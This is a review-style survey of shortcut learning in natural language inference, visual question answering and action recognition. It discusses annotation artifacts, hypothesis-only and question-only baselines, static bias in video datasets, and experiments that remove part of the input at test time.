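# Shortcut learning in natural language inference, visual question answering and action recognition

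## The three tasks, their datasets and the cues in them

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model scores well on a dataset by relying on an easy regularity in the data instead of doing the intended task. A model that sorts photographs of animals, for example, may label anything on grass a cow and score well if cows are usually the only animals shown on grass. Researchers have documented shortcut learning in three quite different tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about images, and naming the action in a video. In all three, models reached high accuracy on large labelled datasets before anyone noticed how well simple regularities in the examples predicted the labels. A cue is a feature of the input that predicts the label in a dataset. It can be the word "not" in a sentence or a pool table in a video.

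### Natural language inference

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. For example, the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock." It contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" and is neutral towards "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family."

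The example comes from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how its 570,152 sentence pairs were built. About 2,500 crowd workers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The three labels are therefore equally common, and always guessing the same one is right about a third of the time. For a tenth of the pairs, four more workers independently chose a label, and at least three of the five judgements agreed in 98% of those cases. This suggests that the labels are mostly sound and that the problem is in the sentences the workers wrote.

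Captions are short and concrete, and Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) aimed to cover a wider range of text in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Their corpus, MNLI, has 433,000 pairs with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides, government documents and fiction. Only five genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set draws on those five and the "mismatched" set on the other five, to test whether a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of text. The mismatched set is a weaker check on cues, because the same pool of 387 annotators wrote and checked the hypotheses, under very similar prompts. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still used both corpora to evaluate large language models.

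People who have to write three sentences for every caption soon fall into a routine. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) looked for traces of such routines by computing how much more often each word occurs with each label than it would if the two were unrelated. Negations such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" point to contradiction. So does "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and so does "cat", probably because so many of the original photographs show dogs. Neutral hypotheses tend to add a cause or a purpose, or an adjective that the premise does not support. Entailed hypotheses replace a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". Length is also informative, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are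 entailments.

Gururangan and colleagues trace some of this to the instructions. In the worked example that every SNLI worker saw, "Two dogs are running through a field" became "There are animals outdoors" for entailment, and the neutral hypothesis added "to catch a stick". But the contradiction, about pets on a couch, has no negation, so the workers must have picked up the habit of using it on their own. There are many cues, and each is rare. None of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction occurs in more than 3.2% of the contradictory hypotheses in SNLI, or 7.6% in MNLI.

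### Visual question answering

A visual question answering system takes an image and a question in ordinary language, such as a photograph of a pizza and "How many slices of pizza are there?", and returns a short answer. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced VQA v1, which became the template for later datasets. It has 614,163 questions on 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes, and another 150,000 questions on 50,000 clip-art scenes. Ten people answered each question. A system's answer earns full marks if at least three of them gave it, and otherwise a third of full marks for each person who did. Most early systems chose from the thousand or so most frequent answers.

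To avoid questions that could be answered without the picture, Agrawal and colleagues told their workers to stump a "smart robot" and to ask only what a person would have to look at the image to answer. But the workers could see the image as they wrote, and people ask about what is plainly in front of them. *Generating Natural Questions About an Image* (2016) describes the VQA questions as mainly literal and visually grounded. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) points out that hardly anyone asks whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none. In VQA v1, the answer to questions that begin "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98% of the time, and a system that answers "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87% on them. The bias is weaker across all yes/no questions, where "yes" makes up 58.83% of the answers. Always answering "yes" to these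 questions still scores 70.81%, because an answer gets full marks if at least three of the ten people asked gave it.

Other cues in the dataset do not depend on the questioner having seen the picture. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and *Yin and Yang* (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015) found that "white" is the right answer to 23% of those that begin "What color are the". These cues come from the choice of photographs as well as the phrasing of the questions. A cue can also reflect a fact about the world. Most bananas are yellow, but a system that gives that answer without looking at the picture has not done the task.

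Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2, which has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, by finding a second, similar image with a different answer for most questions. They explain that balancing the answers over the whole dataset would not have been enough, because a model could still predict the answer from the question's opening words. The answers have to be balanced for each question. Similarly, SNLI's labels are balanced by design, but individual words appear more often with some labels than with others.

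### Action recognition

In action recognition, the input is a short video clip and the output is one action from a fixed list. For example, a ten-second clip of a basketball player might be labelled "dribbling basketball" or "dunking basketball". *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (Kay, Carreira and colleagues, 2017) gives this pair as a case where one still image may not be enough. The task appears to test whether a model can recognize movement, and for some classes it does.

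Two older datasets, UCF101 and HMDB51, recur in this literature. *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012) presents 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 actions. The clips of each action fall into 25 groups, and clips in the same group may share a background or an actor. Kay and colleagues counted only about 2,500 source videos in the whole dataset. Soomro and colleagues tested on one group at a time and trained on the rest, which is a sensible guard against near-duplicates but doesn't help when all 25 groups share a setting. *HMDB* (Kuehne, Jhuang and colleagues, 2011) presents HMDB51, which has 6,766 clips of 51 actions that students picked out of films and web videos.

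Sports have their places. Ball games happen on grass, swimming in water, skiing on snow, and Kuehne and colleagues suspected that this made some datasets too easy. They compared a coarse description of the layout of a scene, taken from three frames, with features that record local shape and motion through the clip:

| Dataset | Source of clips | Layout of the scene | Shape and motion |
|---|---|---|---|
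| UCF50 (forerunner of UCF101) | YouTube | 38.8% | 47.9% |
| Hollywood2 | Films | 21.8% | 51.7% |
| HMDB51 | Films and web video | 13.4% | 20.2% |

Layout comes much closer to matching the richer features on the YouTube clips than on the film clips. Kuehne and colleagues attribute this to amateur camera operators favouring certain vantage points. For UCF101, Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, fitted a simple classifier to the output of a network trained to recognise places, without changing the network. It named the action correctly 59.7% of the time, against 1% by chance. The people were still in the frame, so the figure does not isolate the scenery perfectly, but it is far too high for the people alone to explain.

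Kinetics was meant to be large and varied. It began with 306,245 clips, each from a different YouTube video, covering 400 actions. By 2019 it had grown to 700 actions and about 650,000 clips, according to *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700 Human Action Dataset* (2019). Kay and colleagues searched for videos whose titles matched an action, ran a still-image classifier over the frames, and cut ten seconds around the frames that scored highest. Crowd workers then confirmed or rejected each clip. Kay and colleagues thought the classifier had not narrowed the variety of the clips, since every clip contains hundreds of other frames. They may be right about variety, but a clip cut around a frame that an image classifier scored highly probably contains at least one frame that is enough to identify the action.

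*RESOUND* (Li, Li and Vasconcelos, 2018) introduced the term "representation bias" for the general problem. A dataset has this bias when some representation other than the intended one is enough to do well on it. Li and Vasconcelos (2019) later tried to reduce the bias in *REPAIR* by changing how much each example counts.

### How a classifier learns and how researchers test it

A classifier in any of these tasks ends with the same arithmetic. For each possible label the network computes a number, the logit, and a higher logit means more support for that label. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

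p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for contradiction, neutral and entailment become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. Here it is 0.41 if the pair is a contradiction and 2.41 if it is an entailment. Training changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training examples. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so a confident "contradiction" based on the word "not" lowers it as much as one based on what the two sentences mean.

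Dataset makers usually hold back some examples for testing. If they made those examples in the same way as the training data, the test is in-distribution, and any cue in the training data is also in the test. In natural language inference, for example, the same sort of workers negated the same sort of captions for both. An out-of-distribution test uses data made differently, so the cue may predict a different label or none.

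*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies the rules a model could follow by the data on which they work. Many rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind. Shortcuts work on both but fail out of distribution, where the intended rule still works. In the paper's demonstration, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could separate them by shape, position or the number of white pixels, and no in-distribution test can show which rule it is using. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects around, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position.

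They acknowledge that people decide which rule counts as the intended one. They also note that a convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position in an image. How easy a rule is to learn can therefore depend on the kind of model.

### Dataset bias, formally

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, put the data's side of this into symbols. Let x be the input and y the label. Split the input into b(x), the features that carry the cue, and g(x), the features that bear on the label for the right reason. Assume that once the label is known, b(x) and g(x) tell nothing further about each other. Then the probability of an example in the training data factors as

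p(x, y) = p(b(x)) · p(y | b(x)) · p(g(x) | y)

The symbol q denotes the same quantities in the test data. The last factor is stable, so p(g(x) | y) = q(g(x) | y), and the cue is equally common in both datasets, so p(b(x)) = q(b(x)). The middle factor changes, and this difference, p(y | b(x)) ≠ q(y | b(x)), is the dataset bias.

He and colleagues give the example of the premise "I love dogs" and the hypothesis "I don't love cats", for which the correct label is neutral. Let b(x) record that the hypothesis contains "not", and let g(x) be the meaning of the two sentences. For fixed x, the factorisation makes the probability of each label proportional to p(y | b(x)) · p(g(x) | y). To use invented numbers, suppose that 80% of the training hypotheses with "not" are contradictions and 10% are neutral, and that the model's reading of the meaning favours neutral over contradiction by three to one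 and rules out entailment. Contradiction gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and neutral gets 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the model predicts contradiction with probability 0.73. Among sentences from ordinary users, where "not" might occur equally often with all three labels, the same reading would give neutral a probability of 0.75.

This split is harder to make in real sentences than in theory. "Not" is a cue, but it is also part of a sentence's meaning. He and colleagues accept that deleting such words would destroy information the model needs, and they locate the bias in the link between word and label. In practice, which features belong in b(x) also depends on unseen test data, so someone has to supply a guess from outside. He and colleagues' training method starts from such a guess.

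### One cause or several?

Hurried writers introduced the cues in SNLI and MNLI, and people writing questions while looking at photographs introduced those in VQA. The cues in the sports videos were there before anyone made a dataset. Geirhos and colleagues stress that more data does not remove such cues. Something about training must also explain why models rely on them. The candidate explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained neural networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. If it is the common cause, models rely on "not", "Do you see a" and a swimming pool for the same reason.

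A failure out of distribution does not by itself show that a model prefers simple rules. The model in the worked example had no such preference. It weighed both kinds of evidence correctly for its training data, but still gave the wrong label because its evidence from the meaning was weak and the cue was strong. Better evidence would come from cases where the intended feature is enough to determine every training label and the model follows the cue anyway, or from experiments that hold the predictive strength of two features equal and vary only how simple they are. The order of learning is also evidence, since a model that prefers simple rules should learn the cues early in training. If the three tasks share this cause, a method that finds cues by their simplicity, without being told what they are, should work on sentences, images and video.

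## Classifiers trained on only part of the input

Word counts and answer frequencies show that a dataset has cues, but each cue covers only a few examples, so the counts do not show how much of the dataset a model could solve using all the cues together. To measure that, researchers train a partial-input classifier, which receives input that should not be enough for the task, such as a hypothesis without its premise, a question without its image, or one frame of a video. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in four steps in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The researcher decides which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test example, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and tests it on the reduced test set. Researchers usually compare the model's score with the majority baseline, which is the score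 from always guessing the most common label.

Let h be the part of the input that the classifier sees and y the label. The best possible classifier picks the most probable label for each h, so its accuracy is

Σ_h p(h) · max_y p(y | h)

If h carries no information about the label, p(y | h) equals p(y) and the sum is the share of examples with the most common label. A score reliably above that share therefore means that h predicts the label. But h can also be informative without raising the score. Suppose that 85% of examples have the same label and that a certain word lowers that label's probability to 60%. The best guess is still the most common label, so accuracy stays at 85%.

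### Hypotheses without premises

Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on hypotheses alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, about twice the majority baseline of 34.3%. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against a baseline of about 35%. The near-equal scores on the two MNLI sets suggest that the cues come more from the people who wrote the hypotheses than from the genre of the premises.

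Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, measured how often common words go with each label. In SNLI, 99.7% of the training hypotheses with "Nobody" are contradictions, 91.0% of those with "vacation" are neutral, and 78.8% of those with "outdoors" are entailments. The links are weaker in MNLI, where "never" goes with contradiction 79.0% of the time, "also" with neutral 68.6% of the time, and "Several", the best common word for entailment, with that label only 54.7% of the time. A classifier that used only a list of such words scored 60.2% on SNLI, and 64.4% when the list included short phrases. These simple patterns probably account for most of what fastText learned. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis with "nobody is" or "nobody has" in the data it analyses is a contradiction.

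Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the check on ten datasets with a neural sentence encoder in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), published the same year as Gururangan and colleagues' paper. The datasets differ in where their hypotheses came from. For SNLI and MNLI, workers wrote a hypothesis to fit a given label. For five others, people only judged existing pairs, and for the remaining three, a program converted annotations made for another purpose into sentence pairs.

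| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Hypothesis only | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written for a label | 69.00% | 34.28% |
| MNLI (matched, development set) | Written for a label | 55.52% | 35.45% |
| SciTail | Judged | 66.56% | 60.04% |
| JOCI | Judged | 62.61% | 57.26% |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 85.27% | 85.27% |
| SICK | Judged | 56.87% | 56.87% |
| MPE | Judged | 42.40% | 42.40% |
| SPR | Converted | 86.57% | 65.44% |
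| FN+ | Converted | 61.11% | 57.48% |
| DPR | Converted | 49.95% | 49.95% |

"Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference" (2018) tested a classifier that was given only the hypothesis, without the premise, on ten datasets. It beat the majority-class baseline on six of them. The margins were largest where people had written hypotheses to fit a given label, which is consistent with the explanation that hurried writers leave cues to the label. But the classifier also beat the baseline on SPR and FN+, whose hypotheses were generated automatically, so such cues can arise without hurried writers.

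In FN+, the cue is whether the hypothesis is grammatical. The program made many of its false hypotheses by replacing a word with one that people had rejected as a paraphrase, which turned "That is the way the system works", for example, into "That is the road the system works". Poliak and colleagues sampled the classifier's correct answers and found that 88% of the hypotheses it had labeled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had labeled not entailed.

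The hypotheses in SPR state that someone or something in the premise had a certain property. Without using the premises, the classifier could label "Experts were sentient" as probably true and "The campaign was sentient" as false, and it beat the best published result on the dataset, which was 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues do not regard this as strictly wrong, since it draws on a regularity of the world. The word "experts" is a cue but not necessarily a dataset bias, because experts are sentient in other datasets too. A high score from a partial-input classifier does not show whether the classifier used a dataset bias or a regularity of the world.

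Testing a hypothesis-only classifier on other datasets can help show whether the patterns it learned are specific to its training data. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2019) trained such a model on SNLI and measured how well it ranked examples with a given label above those without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.85 on SNLI, about 0.63 on MNLI and SICK, and 0.51 on JOCI. A model trained on MNLI hypotheses scored 0.46 on JOCI, slightly worse than guessing. Some habits of the crowd workers who wrote the training hypotheses therefore carry over to other datasets, even to SICK, whose hypotheses were not written to fit a label, but on JOCI they are useless or misleading.

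Hypotheses written by language models contain stronger cues than those written by crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023, and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. They then trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on hypotheses alone. It scored 72% on the human-written data and between 86% and 96% on the three machine-written sets. Ten well-chosen words were enough to exceed 60% on each machine-written set, but on SNLI ten words barely beat the baseline. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, nearly always in a contradiction.

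Some of these patterns have a visible source in the instructions, where the entailed hypothesis in the worked example begins with "There". In Mistral's output, 99% of the hypotheses with a capitalised "There" are entailments. Other patterns seem to occur in human writing too, since BERT trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on new human-written ones. At least GPT-4's labels were mostly sound, as Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of a sample.

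### Questions without images

Agrawal and colleagues tested question-only models, often called "blind" models, in the paper that introduced VQA v1. They also asked people to answer the questions without seeing the pictures. The table gives accuracy by type of answer. The people and the models answered questions from different parts of the test data.

| Who answers, and from what | Yes/no | Number | Other | All |
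|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 70.81% | 0.39% | 1.15% | 29.66% |
| Commonest answer for the question type | 71.03% | 35.77% | 9.38% | 37.54% |
| People, question only | 67.60% | 25.77% | 21.22% | 40.81% |
| Network, question only | 78.41% | 34.68% | 30.03% | 50.39% |
| Network, question and image | 80.50% | 36.77% | 43.08% | 57.75% |

The question-only network scores within about seven points of the network that also receives the image. A model given only the image scored 28.13%, slightly less than always answering "yes", so the cues are mainly in the questions. *Visual Question Answering* (2016), a survey, reports that question-only models also beat image-only models on two other datasets, DAQUAR and COCO-QA.

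The people are a useful comparison because they have ordinary knowledge of things like bananas and fire hydrants but don't know how often each answer occurs in the dataset. They scored almost ten points lower than the network. Part of that gap may come from wording, since an answer has to match the recorded one exactly. But wording can hardly explain the results on yes/no questions, where people who read the question did worse than a rule that always answers "yes". Much of the network's advantage must therefore come from the habits of the question writers.

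The most common answer to questions that begin "How many" is "2", which Goyal and colleagues found to be correct for 39% of them. Agrawal and colleagues instead measured its share of all numerical answers about photographs, which was 26.04%. The words "What sport is" predict "tennis" about as well as "How many" predicts "2". With a simple encoding of the question, Agrawal and colleagues found that adding the image raised accuracy on "what sport" questions from 37.96% to 81.12% but lowered it on "how many" questions from 43.78% to 40.33%. A model can learn to use the image despite a strong cue in the question if the image is easy to use, and a tennis court is much easier to recognise than objects are to count.

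Goyal and colleagues found that a question-only model's score fell only from 48.21% on VQA v1 to 43.01% on v2, although v2's paired images should leave such a model little to learn. The score for always answering "yes" also fell, from 27.38% to 24.04%, so the model's lead over that baseline shrank only from 20.83 to 18.97 points. The larger v2 training set helped a little, as the model scored 41.47% when trained on a v2 set the size of v1's. On the official v2 test set, a question-only model scored 44.26%, against 25.98% for always answering "yes". The balancing was incomplete, partly because workers could not find a suitable second image for 22% of the questions.

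Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, measured how accurately questions can be answered from their opening words alone. Giving the most common training answer for each question type scored 35.13% on VQA v1 and 32.06% on v2. The blind model, which reads the whole question but doesn't see the image, scored 13 points higher on v1 and 11 points higher on v2.

Current language models have already learned a great deal before they are trained on a given dataset, so the check needs a further step. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided a benchmark's test questions into five parts. They trained a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every question had been used for testing. They then subtracted the model's score without this training. The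 difference measures what the model learned from the benchmark's own regularities, separately from what it had learned before.

On VSI-Bench, which asks about objects and distances in videos of rooms, training raised the text-only score from 24.7% to 42.7%. On CV-Bench, which tests spatial judgements about images, it rose from 47.3% to 60.3%. Templates generate the questions in both benchmarks, and some of the cues are obvious. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2", and books are the correct answer to 60 of the 64 CV-Bench questions that ask whether books or some other object is closer to the camera. Measured the same way, training did not raise the model's score on MMMU, a collection of questions that require specialist knowledge. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could still answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU without the images, which Brown and colleagues attribute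 mostly to what it had learned earlier.

A model that has not been trained on a benchmark can also miss its cues. Without such training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on the multiple-choice questions of VSI-Bench (25.5%) as on MMStar (24.2%), whose designers had selected questions that need the image. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%. These scores come from ready-made language models and apparently not from a classifier trained on the dataset's hypotheses, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that the dataset is free of cues.

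### Video without motion or people

For video, the usual partial input is a single frame. *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (2022) trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on random frames from UCF101 to find actions that are hard to recognize from a still image. Of the dataset's five action groups, only Body Motion had five or more actions with accuracy below 25%. Accuracy was generally higher for sports and for interactions between people. Random guessing gets about 1%, so even 25% would be a good score for a model given no information about movement.

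*Human Action Recognition without Human* (Yun He, Shirakabe and colleagues, 2016) uses a system with two networks, one for the colour frames and one for optical flow, which records how each point in the picture moves from one frame to the next. On UCF101, the colour network alone scored 74.86% overall and the two together scored 84.30%. (The system's original developers had reported 79.8% and 90.9%.) Appearance without motion is therefore enough to get nearly nine-tenths of the full score. Li and Vasconcelos call this static bias and note that earlier studies had found the same problem in Kinetics.

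A frame can reveal an action through the setting, an object or a person's posture, and posture is a legitimate clue to an action such as playing the violin. To isolate the setting, Yun He and colleagues blacked out the centre of every frame, where the person usually is. The two networks together still named the action correctly in 47.42% of the test videos. With only the centre visible, they scored 56.91%.

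This experiment is often mentioned alongside partial-input classifiers, but Yun He and colleagues trained their networks on unmasked videos and used masked ones only for testing. A network trained on masked videos might well do better, so 47.42% is probably an underestimate of how much the surroundings reveal. The drop from 84.30% is also hard to interpret, because masking removed the person but also added a large black area unlike anything in the training videos, and either change could have caused errors.

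The mask is also crude because it stays in the middle of the frame wherever the person goes, so parts of people remain visible in some videos. Even so, the network for colour frames scored 45.33% on the masked videos and the network for optical flow only 26.80%, which suggests that most of the useful information outside the centre was in how the scene looked. Since 47.42% and 56.91% add up to more than 100%, at least 4% of the videos must have been recognisable both from the centre alone and from the surroundings alone.

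### When a partial-input classifier fails

A low score might seem to clear a dataset, and dataset makers have used it that way. Feng and colleagues built an artificial example to show the mistake. It has six code words. Each premise consists of A, C or E, each hypothesis of B, D or F, and the pair determines the label:

| Premise | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis D | Hypothesis F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
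| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

If three premises are each paired with the same three hypotheses, and each of the three labels occurs once per premise and once per hypothesis, a classifier given only the premise or only the hypothesis can do no better than guess. A classifier given both can still score 100% by memorising the nine pairs, without understanding any of them.

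Real datasets also have cues that are visible only in the full input. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, against 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Because the labels are equally common, about 96% of such hypotheses are entailments. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect this cue because it doesn't see the premise.

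Feng and colleagues looked for further cases by giving a hypothesis-only BERT classifier one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.10% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the word "camera", it correctly answered contradiction, apparently because children in the training captions smile at cameras. They treat all of this gain as evidence of cues because the extra word looks useless to a person. That is convincing for "camera" but less so for another of their examples, where a person could reasonably guess entailment from the word "train" and the hypothesis "A boy is playing with toys".

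A hypothesis-only classifier can also fail because it is weak. DPR tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. A program turned the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient" into the true hypothesis "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient" and a false one in which the people are obedient. Because the hypothesis repeats nearly the whole premise, Poliak and colleagues expected the dataset to favour a hypothesis-only classifier. Theirs scored no better than guessing, but neither did the best published system with access to the premise, which scored 49.5%. A stronger model might well find the answer in the hypothesis.

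### From the dataset to the full model

A high score from a classifier trained on part of the input shows that a model could do well while ignoring the premise or the image, but not that a model trained on the full input does ignore it. Gururangan and colleagues tried to test this by splitting the SNLI test set into easy examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. Three leading models of the time, all given the premise as well, scored between 92.4% and 93.4% on the easy examples and between 69.4% and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on cues. But about 70% is still twice what guessing would get, and the classifier had got every hard example wrong using the hypothesis alone, so the models must also have been using the premise. Liu and colleagues later found that RoBERTa, a pretrained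 language model from 2019, scored 82.7% on the same hard examples and 91.7% on the whole test set.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether NLI models ignore the premise. They took SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain cues. They rewrote each premise to change the correct label and kept the hypothesis the same. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is in a lush green field, and in the new one the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, so the correct label changes from contradiction to entailment. A model that relies only on the hypothesis must give the same answer to both versions.

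Srikanth and Rudinger edited 50 examples for each of the six possible changes of label. RoBERTa trained on full SNLI examples gave the new label between 76% and 90% of the time in five of the six groups, but only 42% of the time when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. They also made 300 similar edits to examples from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and the model got about three-quarters of those right. They describe the model as "consistently achieving above 70% accuracy", which is not true of the neutral-to-entailment edits.

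That figure is imprecise because it comes from only fifty examples, but the shortfall is too large to be chance. A cue in the hypothesis would also produce such a shortfall. Neutral hypotheses often contain added purposes and details, and a model that has learned to link these with "neutral" may keep predicting that label even when the new premise supports them. The average across all six groups is about 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set, so the model used the premise, but the hypothesis probably still led it to some wrong answers. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) likewise found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the dataset. A partial-input classifier's score measures the dataset, so finding out what a full model relies on requires experiments on that model.

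## Trained models tested with part of the input missing

In one type of experiment, researchers train a model on complete examples and remove part of the input only at test time. The missing part may be the premise, the image, every noun in both sentences or the motion in a video. Any remaining accuracy above chance does not depend on the missing part. Yun He and colleagues ran this kind of test on videos with the centre blacked out.

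As with those videos, a model may lose accuracy both because information is missing and because the input looks unfamiliar. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports figures that separate the two effects. RoBERTa trained on ordinary MNLI examples scored 87.8% on ordinary test examples and 72.8% on the same examples without nouns. When the training examples also lacked nouns, it scored 77.7% on the test examples without nouns, so about five of the fifteen lost points came from the unfamiliar input. Even so, removing part of the input only at test time measures the model that people actually use, whereas a partial-input classifier is a different model.

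A model that stays accurate when part of the input is removed may still use that part when it is present. For example, a contradiction may contain both "not" and two nouns that cannot describe the same thing. A model may use both clues when it has them and still answer correctly with only one.

A model can stay accurate for several reasons when part of the input is missing. The rest of the input may contain a cue. The model may be able to answer from general knowledge, as when a question about a diagram of the heart asks which organ pumps blood. Or it may have memorised the test item, because benchmarks circulate on the web and language models train on web text. Only reliance on a cue in the dataset counts as a shortcut in the sense used here. General knowledge usually holds outside the dataset too, and a memorised answer raises the score on one item without giving the model a rule for others.

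### Inference without the premise

Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Learn, Ground*, replaced the premise with "Something is happening" instead of deleting it, which would have left the model with an empty field. The replacement neither supports nor rules out most hypotheses, so a model that uses the premise correctly should nearly always answer neutral and match the original label about a third of the time. They used 276 easy and 285 hard SNLI hypotheses, as classified by Gururangan and colleagues.

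Without the real premises, RoBERTa fine-tuned on inference data gave the original label for 51.4% of the easy hypotheses and 28.1% of the hard ones. With the real premises, it scored 98.9% and 83.1%. The 51.4% shows that RoBERTa based some of its answers on the hypothesis. But Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier gets every easy example right by definition, so RoBERTa correctly labelled only about half of the examples that can be labelled from the hypothesis alone. The odd premise may have pushed it towards neutral, or it may rely on the hypothesis less than a classifier trained only on hypotheses does. The score on the hard hypotheses is close enough to the third expected from guessing that the difference could be due to chance.

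Ignatev and colleagues also tested their own method, which uses an image generator to turn the premise into a picture and then asks GPT-4o whether the hypothesis fits it. With the uninformative premise, this method scored 45.5% on the easy hypotheses and 37.0% on the hard ones, a much smaller gap than RoBERTa's, suggesting that it relied less on the hypothesis. But with the real premises, it was less accurate than RoBERTa on the hard examples, at 74.7%.

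### Inference without nouns

In 2021, Talman and colleagues removed all the nouns from MNLI and found that fine-tuned models kept much of their accuracy, although people found many of the resulting pairs hard or impossible to label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the test with eight large language models. Four have public weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3. The other four, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7, ran on a cloud service. They gave each model the two sentences and asked it to answer "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", without training it on the task. They compared the results with those of fine-tuned encoders such as RoBERTa, which had been trained on thousands of labelled pairs.

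The main comparison is between MNLI and ANLI, an inference dataset whose writers tried to produce hypotheses that strong models would get wrong. A hypothesis that a model can label from an obvious cue doesn't fool it, so this procedure discourages such cues. Because the models start from different scores on the two datasets, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report the share of above-chance accuracy that each model keeps:

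R = 100 × (s_removed − c) / (s_full − c)

Here s_full is accuracy on the full input, s_removed is accuracy after the removal, and c is the score from guessing, which is 33.3% for three labels. For RoBERTa on MNLI without nouns, R is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72%.

Language models need a further correction because they favour a single answer when part of the input is missing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of ordinary MNLI items and to 87% of those without nouns. For models that expose a score for each possible answer, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtract each answer's average score over all items from its score on the current item, then choose the highest result. This removes a constant preference for one answer without using the correct answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 22% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI without the correction and 49% with it.

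With nouns removed, the seven language models that answer directly kept 36% to 70% on MNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. RoBERTa kept 72% and 24%. Size made little difference on MNLI, where the 7B and 32B OLMo models, trained on the same data, kept 68% and 70%. Shuffling all the words produced a similar contrast, with the four open-weight models keeping 32% to 52% on MNLI and 2% to 18% on ANLI.

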